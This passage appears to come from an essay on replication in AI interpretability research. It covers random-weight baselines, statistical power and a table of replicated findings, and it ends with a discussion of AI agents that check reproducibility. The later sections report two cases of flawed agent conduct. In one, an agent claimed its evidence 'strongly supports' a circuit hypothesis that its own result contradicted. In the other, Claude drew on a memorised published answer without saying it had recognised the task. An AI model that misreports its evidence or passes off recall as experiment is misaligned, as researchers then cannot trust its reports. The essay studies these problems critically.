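Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has similar problems, and that correcting for multiple tests solves only the easiest of them. They randomized the weights of BERT, an older language model from Google, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. A correction would probably remove the correlations, but it wouldn't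 remove every such result because some of the information comes from the words themselves, as with SAEs trained on random transformers.

Their solution is to compare the trained network with random versions of itself, and not just with guessing. If B is the number of random networks,

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) ÷ (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A small team using 20 can therefore reach the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the trained network scores better than all of them.

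The team applied this test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. For the third task, predicting the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, the team kept the trained token embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% by the end of the network with random layers, and the trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones. Much of the location information found in the model is therefore already present in the token embeddings.

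The null result for sentiment doesn't rule out a difference between the trained and random networks. Later layers trended upward relative to the random networks, and a larger test might have detected a difference. The test also compares many random networks with a single trained one, so it can show that this BERT differs from random BERTs, but not that another trained model would.

#### Explanations as estimates

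Méloux and colleagues also make a broader proposal, which is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher specifies which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation to consider, and how to measure errors. The best explanation, e, is the one with the lowest average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, answer that e predicts)

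where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The researcher should report how much error remains, how much the result would change with different data, and whether other explanations do equally well.

More data can't always settle that last point. The team gives the example of a network that copies an input of 0 or 1 to two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. A circuit containing only one part reproduces the output perfectly when the other part is set to zero. Two replicators could therefore find different circuits and appear to contradict each other. Choosing the smaller circuit doesn't help, because both are the same size. Changing the values of A and B directly shows that both circuits are incomplete. If the input is 0 and a researcher forces A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only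 A, which leaves the circuit that contains both.

#### Objections

A successful probe on a random network isn't necessarily a false discovery, because the information may really be there. Méloux and colleagues accept this for parts of speech. The mistake is to claim that training put the information there or that the network uses it, so the right comparison depends on the claim. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, compares trained networks with untrained ones because every concept easily passed a common alternative test, shuffling the data, which made that test useless.

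Random weights can also be the wrong control. Jacopin's steering effect in Gemma peaked sharply at the last token, and a control using random features in the trained model showed that the position of this peak was not specific to rhymes. His other control alone might have suggested that the peak was related to rhyming, because the steering effect disappeared in a copy of Gemma with random weights.

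Some researchers believe that a network implements one true algorithm and that the aim is to find it. Méloux and colleagues reply that the evidence must still single out that algorithm, and their framework tests whether it does. Others expect better methods to solve the problem without a new statistical framework. The team answers that many recent improvements, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are themselves statistical remedies. This argument is persuasive for those controls, but researchers can adopt them without the rest of the framework, and the team says that papers need not use its notation.

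A more practical view is that an explanation is good if it helps with a real task. Méloux and colleagues largely agree, but point out that a test of usefulness also needs a baseline. They exempt exploratory work because its purpose is to generate hypotheses. The exemption is sensible, but readers may not notice when a blog post is exploratory.

Some methods find few or no features in random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 features in untrained copies of three language models and found none in Qwen or Gemma and 11 in Mistral. The only way to find out how a particular method behaves is to run this control.

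### Checks that a small team can afford

A random control should match the real intervention in everything except the supposed cause. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced their concept vectors with random noise of the same size. The noise moved the model towards "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. Results can mislead without this control. Reblitz-Richardson found that steering Llama 3.1 8B along a "harmfulness" direction reversed 23% of its decisions to answer or refuse. In a later test with random directions of the same length, the harmfulness direction reversed no decisions, while some of the random ones reversed more than half of the borderline cases.

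Using several prompts and random seeds protects against results that depend on one lucky or unlucky choice. The first version of Jacopin's line-break experiment used one poem and 20 lines per condition, too few to distinguish a rate near zero from anything below 40%. After a reviewer asked about its power, he repeated it with up to four poems per combination and three seeds, and only then discovered that steering was changing the first word of the line. The first version had also reported that steering made Llama rhyme less often. In the larger experiment this comparison gave p = 0.048, which missed the threshold of about 0.004 (0.05 ÷ 12) that he had set because there were 12 comparisons. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that makes such corrections, accounts for grouped trials and calculates power.

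A positive control is a case in which the effect should appear if the method works. Reblitz-Richardson wanted to know whether the direction for refusal in OLMo 3 7B lay within a group of directions for moral content. The positive controls, directions already known to be moral, scored 0.40 to 0.47 on the measure, but random directions could score as high as 0.56. The measure could not distinguish a moral direction from a random one at that position, so a low score for refusal would not have been evidence that it lay outside the group.

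The Llama 405B replicator suspected that a small difference in the injection code might explain the null result. Running the same code on Gemma 3 27B with the concept "trees", which Gemma nearly always detects, would have been a good check. Gemma needs about 54 GB of memory, so it fits on one of the eight cards in the rented server.

Researchers can easily report absolute effect sizes and the minimum detectable effect, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines as the smallest difference that an experiment can reliably distinguish from noise. Jacopin calculated that his larger experiment could detect a change of rhyme if it occurred in at least 1.3% to 6.1% of lines, depending on the model and transcoder. Readers can therefore see that the experiment excludes an effect like Anthropic's 70%, but not one that occurs in 1% of lines.

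It is best to calculate how many trials an experiment needs before renting a server. Reblitz-Richardson considered running a larger version of one experiment on Llama, but measurements saved from the first run showed that no realistic number of trials would settle the question. The model already refused nearly every request in the test, so its refusal rate could hardly increase.

One sentence would have been enough to explain that the Llama 405B experiment, with 20 trials per combination, had a 95% chance of detecting a success rate of 14% or more for two concepts at the layer and strengths tested.

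## How often published findings have held up

Even a well-powered replication tests only one finding. Learning how often interpretability findings hold up in general would require testing a representative set of them and publishing every result, which nobody seems to have done. The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has sections on evaluation and open problems, but its table of contents lists none on replication. Its code notebooks reproduce some key findings as worked examples for readers, but don't count successes and failures. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, an essay by a researcher seeking money for a replication team, states that nobody has systematically checked empirical AI safety papers either. Lan and colleagues mention one organisation, Second Look Research, that aims to replicate interpretability and safety work in one place.

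There is therefore no success rate to quote for interpretability, though there is something closer to one for machine learning as a whole. *RECLAIM* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can reproduce papers, reports that Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers without the original code and succeeded with 162 (64%). That result dates from 2019 and is weak evidence about interpretability.

The counts that do exist for interpretability measure how researchers write. Joshi's team compared wording and methods. *Position* (2026), which calls on researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, reports an audit of 30 papers based on their abstracts. Even this audit was hard to do consistently. On one question, a second coder's judgments matched the earlier ones barely more often than chance would predict (κ = 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

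### The cases so far

Without a census, the best available evidence is a list of individual cases. The table below includes only those with a named original and a named replication, and sorts them into four outcomes:

- **Recovered:** the effect appeared again, and nothing in the new work undermined the original account of it.
- **Recovered with a different explanation:** the effect appeared again, but the new evidence favoured another account.
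- **Partly recovered:** the effect appeared only for some models, prompts, features or measures.
- **Not recovered:** the effect did not appear, for whatever reason.

In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien described the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. Goodfire used this circuit to test its cross-layer transcoders and found relevant features, but also some differences from the published mechanism.

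*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested whether Claude represents a word more strongly when told to think about it while writing an unrelated sentence. *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* extends this test to 14 open models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. A few values in Gemma 3's residual stream are enormous, which made its results very noisy until the replicators subtracted the average activation. Without that correction, they might have reported that Gemma 3 failed the test.

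| Claim | Original | Replication | Model tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Same | Recovered |
| Its representation of the board is non-linear | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Same | Recovered with a different explanation |
| CCS finds truth because truth is consistent | Burns and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues | One of the originals, and Chinchilla | Recovered with a different explanation |
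| CCS separates true statements from false ones | Burns and colleagues | Levinstein and Herrmann | LLaMA 30B | Not recovered |
| Activation oracles work far beyond their training | Karvonen and colleagues | Jakkli and colleagues | Qwen3 32B | Partly recovered |
| A small circuit achieves 87% faithfulness on IOI | Kevin Wang and colleagues | Miller and colleagues | Same | Partly recovered |
| Networks combine rearrangements by multiplying matrices | Chughtai and colleagues | Stander and colleagues | New networks of the same kind | Recovered with a different explanation |
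| The same networks work by sorting rearrangements into blocks | Stander and colleagues | Wu, Jaburi and colleagues | New networks of the same kind | Recovered with a different explanation |
| A few late heads favour a known fact or a false statement | Ortu and colleagues | Dotsinski and colleagues | Same | Recovered |
| The model holds the fact at the subject's position | Ortu and colleagues | Dotsinski and colleagues | Same (Pythia 6.9B) | Not recovered |
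| Altering two heads brings back the true answer | Ortu and colleagues | Dotsinski and colleagues | GPT-2 small (same) and Llama 3.1 8B | Partly recovered |
| The circuit for choosing a later year | Hanna, Liu and Variengien | Goodfire | Same | Partly recovered |
| SAE features in a one-layer model are interpretable | Bricken and colleagues | Nanda | Another one-layer model | Recovered |
| SAE features match their labels and steer accordingly | Templeton and colleagues | Ronge and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Partly recovered |
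| Each token needs only a small share of the neurons | Tigges and colleagues | inneratom-ai | 23 open models | Partly recovered |
| Steering changes the rhyme from one position only | Anthropic | Jacopin | Four small models | Recovered with a different explanation |
| That position is the line break | Anthropic | Jacopin | Four small models | Not recovered |
| That position is the line break | Anthropic | Maar and colleagues; *Where's the Plan?* | 23 and 14 open models | Partly recovered |
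| Features for the planned rhyme are active early | Anthropic | Jacopin; Nainani and colleagues | Small models | Not recovered |
| The model writes towards a rhyme it has chosen | Anthropic | Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen3 models | Partly recovered |
| The model reaches "Austin" from "Dallas" through "Texas" | Anthropic | Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Recovered |
| A model can report an injected concept | Lindsey | Lederman and Mahowald; Macar and colleagues | Three large open models | Recovered |
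| A model can report an injected concept | Lindsey | Singh and colleagues; Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Several, mostly 27B to 72B | Partly recovered |
| A model can report an injected concept | Lindsey | Hahami and colleagues; *Introspection or entropy?* | Llama 3.1 8B; 14 open models | Recovered with a different explanation |
| It can name the concept | Lindsey | Lederman and Mahowald | Two large open models | Partly recovered |
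| It can report and name the concept in one answer | Lindsey | *Emergent Introspection Does Not Replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* | Llama 3.1 405B | Not recovered |
| A model can strengthen a representation on request | Lindsey | *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* | 14 open models | Recovered |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. For example, Farquhar's result could count as a success if judged only by the headline accuracy of CCS, or as a failure if judged by what the probe detects.

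The basic observation usually replicated, but the original explanation often did not. Four of the six new explanations concern probes and circuits, where the second team could inspect the same network or train a similar one. Claims about location, such as the subject's position, the line break and the exact membership of the IOI circuit, also replicated less reliably than the behaviour they were supposed to explain. SAE results held up better for selected features than for features in general. Open models were better at detecting an injected concept than at naming it.

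Only one of the five failures involved a model that the original team had studied. The failed claim was about the subject's position in Pythia, and the original results had not supported it either.

### Why the table is not a success rate

Five of the table's 27 lines are failures, but that fraction is not a good estimate of how often interpretability findings fail to replicate, because the sample is very unrepresentative of the literature. Fourteen lines concern findings from Anthropic, and five of those concern a single experiment. Most interpretability papers are not in the table because nobody has published a replication of them.

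How replicators choose papers affects what they find. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* lists five criteria for choosing them: influence, how much other research depends on the paper, apparent vulnerability, difficulty and recency. These are sensible criteria for a small budget, but a team that picks vulnerable papers will find more failures than it would in a random sample. The essay acknowledges this danger and compares searching for bad papers to searching for haunted houses, where the investigators always come back with a story. The team behind the essay is considering letting the community vote on which papers to test. That would reduce the influence of the team's own suspicions, but voters would presumably still choose famous papers.

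A simple calculation shows how much selection can matter. Let f be the true share of findings that would fail a fair test, and let k be how many times more likely a failing finding is to enter the published record than a sound one. The share of failures in the record is then

kf ÷ (kf + 1 − f)

Suppose 20% of findings would fail to replicate. If replicators favor doubtful findings, and so are three times as likely to test one that would fail as one that would hold up, 43% of published replications will be failures. If they also publish failures twice as often as successes, the share rises to 60%. The bias can also go the other way. Replicators who can't tell a false finding from a bug in their own code may not publish their failures. If that makes failures half as likely as successes to be published, and there is no other bias, the share is only 11%.

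Nobody knows how often interpretability findings hold up, partly because many results are hard to find. Lan and colleagues note that replications and small counter-results are scattered across blog posts, Twitter threads, Discord servers and private messages, some of which may disappear. The repeat of the emergent-misalignment experiment is one example. A reader of the *Principles* essay suggested that the leading companies may already replicate important papers internally before adopting a method. The author doubted this, and added that outsiders wouldn't benefit from results the companies kept private.

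The total also depends on what counts as one claim. Jacopin's paper appears in three lines because he divided Anthropic's finding into three parts. A less careful replicator would have reported one failure, and one who divided the finding further might have reported ten. Outside interpretability, *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) divides 20 papers into 2,190 claims. A success rate per claim at that level of detail isn't comparable with a success rate per paper.

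Finally, the table uses the same label for failures on the original model and failures on new models, such as the null result on Llama 3.1 405B. A proper census would record the two separately and give the statistical power of each test.

### The nearest thing to a systematic check

Bai and colleagues came closest to a systematic check with MechEvalAgent, the AI agent that found the wrongly calculated correlation described earlier. They applied the same checklist to 30 interpretability projects. An AI research agent produced 20 of them, ten repeating known results and ten investigating open questions. The other ten were code repositories that human researchers published with their papers, including well-known work on editing facts in GPT models.

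Over 90% of the 30 projects had at least one reproducibility failure, but the checklist is long and strict. It covers whether each block of code runs and does what the description claims, whether someone can restore the software environment, and whether the repeated numbers fall within 5% of the originals. A project can also fail for having redundant code. The agent evaluated every project three times, and a single "fail" was enough to fail an item. When Bai and colleagues required two fails out of three, more items passed.

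Many of the failures were ordinary software problems like those described earlier. In one human-written repository, on how models track the beliefs of characters in a story, a notebook would not open because its file lacked closing brackets. Another, on removing concepts from a model, lacked the code for its probes and for its tests against attacks. The missing code is more serious because nobody can check those results from the repository, but neither problem is evidence that the finding is false.

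The human-written repositories passed 78.9% of checklist items on average, compared with 75.0% for the agent's repeats of known results and 75.7% for its open-ended projects. This is a share of items, not of projects, and the two can be very different. Ten of the items about reproducibility apply to every project. If a project had a 78.9% chance of passing each one independently, it would fail at least one of them

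1 − 0.789¹⁰ ≈ 91%

of the time. The items are not really independent, and the 78.9% covers other parts of the checklist too, but the calculation shows that most projects can fail somewhere even when most checks succeed.

Six of the ten human-written projects passed the check for error bars or statistical tests, but none of the agent's 20 projects did. However, every failure to generalise to a new model, example or task was in a human-written repository. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to demonstration code that works only with particular architectures. The generalisation test was lenient, since one successful example on a new model was enough to pass.

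Three of the paper's authors served as the human judges, only one per project. They agreed with the agent on more than 80% of items overall, but only 30–40% of the time on whether code was redundant. The agent caught 67 of the 87 failures the judges had found and reported 51 more. The judges rated the agent's evaluations above 4.7 out of 5, but they were rating their own team's tool. An outside panel with two judges per project would have made these figures much more convincing.

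The experiment gives a good reason to run code instead of just reading it. When the agent could see only the report, or could read the code but not run it, its agreement with the judges fell to about 45%, and it gave too many projects failing marks. A census based on reading papers could therefore make the field look worse than it is.

### When an agent already knows the answer

In one project, the research agent looked for the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. The circuit it found achieved −4.2% of the full model's performance, yet the agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating what it had learned about the published result. If so, an agent's agreement with a famous paper may not be a replication.

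In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits from the literature and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent could read attention patterns, patch activations, use the logit lens and write its own test prompts. GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with the published ones. The results looked competitive with the human analyses.

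The team then asked Claude to describe the IOI circuit without running any experiments. Claude listed specific heads by layer and number and described their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit.

This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and gave explanations that didn't perfectly match the published ones. For at least one other circuit, one that tracks the object in each box, Claude could guess a plausible algorithm without citing the paper. Only a few such circuits are well known, and their components tend to do similar jobs, so an informed guess has a good chance of being right.

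To find out whether the agent used its experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with shuffled values:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The agent's accuracy on IOI barely fell when the evidence was scrambled with low levels of noise (α), but it dropped substantially when α exceeded 0.7. Memory alone can't explain the agent's performance, because scrambling the evidence would then have made no difference. The stable scores at lower noise levels are harder to interpret, because the agent may have been relying on memory or may have detected the real pattern despite the noise.

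The published answer can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that behaviour. When the team checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An evaluation that treats the published label as correct would penalise an agent for noticing this.

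Researchers in other fields have removed identifying details from studies to try to test whether AI agents reproduce findings from memory. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), agents rarely identified a paper from its anonymised data and code, so they probably weren't just recalling its results. The best-known interpretability papers would be harder to anonymise. Anyone familiar with the field would recognise a prompt about Mary and John going to the store, and changing the names would hardly disguise it.

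### What cheap agents could add

Agents could still make a large survey of published findings practical. Bai's judges spent an average of 3.35 hours on each human-written repository, while the agent took about one hour. At the human rate, checking 100 repositories would take 335 hours, or around eight weeks of full-time work. If 70% of a random sample of 100 papers passed, the 95% margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. That would be precise enough to distinguish a field where most results hold up from one where only half do.

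How findings are sampled would matter more than how fast they are replicated. An agent has no career reason to prefer famous papers or to leave a dull successful replication unreported, so its operators could give it a random sample of findings and publish every outcome. They would first have to decide which findings to sample from. A list of conference papers would miss much of Anthropic's work, while a list of forum posts would include many exploratory results that their authors never presented as firm.

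Current agents would also fail to reproduce many sound papers, so their success rates depend as much on the agent as on the papers. In *RECLAIM*, which covers machine learning in general, the strongest agent reproduced 41% of papers when the code, data and weights were all available, 27% when it had to train the model first, and 12% when there was no code.

A census of replication results would need to record why each failure happened. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* is a useful model. Its agent reproduced 1,694 of the 2,190 claims, came close on 76 and failed on 420. Of those failures, 251 came from problems with the data, 47 from analyses the papers had not described fully enough and 48 from the agent's mistakes.

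If human experts rechecked a random subset, they could also correct the overall rate. Suppose the agent wrongly fails a share a of sound findings and wrongly passes a share b of unsound ones. The true share of sound findings is then

(share that the agent passes − b) ÷ (1 − a − b)

If the agent passes 59% of findings, fails 20% of the true ones (a) and passes 10% of the false ones (b), then the share of findings that are true is 0.49 ÷ 0.70, or 70%. The experts would need to recheck passes as well as failures, because an agent that recalls the published answer will pass findings it has not really tested.

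*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the papers or their code, and had the agents design their own tests. This is closer to independent replication than rerunning the original code is. Three human experts rated the best system's work at 83% for experimental design and 92% for execution, but these scores don't show how many of the 16 claims held up. Publishing a verdict on each claim, along with a check of what the agents could recall without running experiments, would provide a small amount of evidence on how often published findings hold up.
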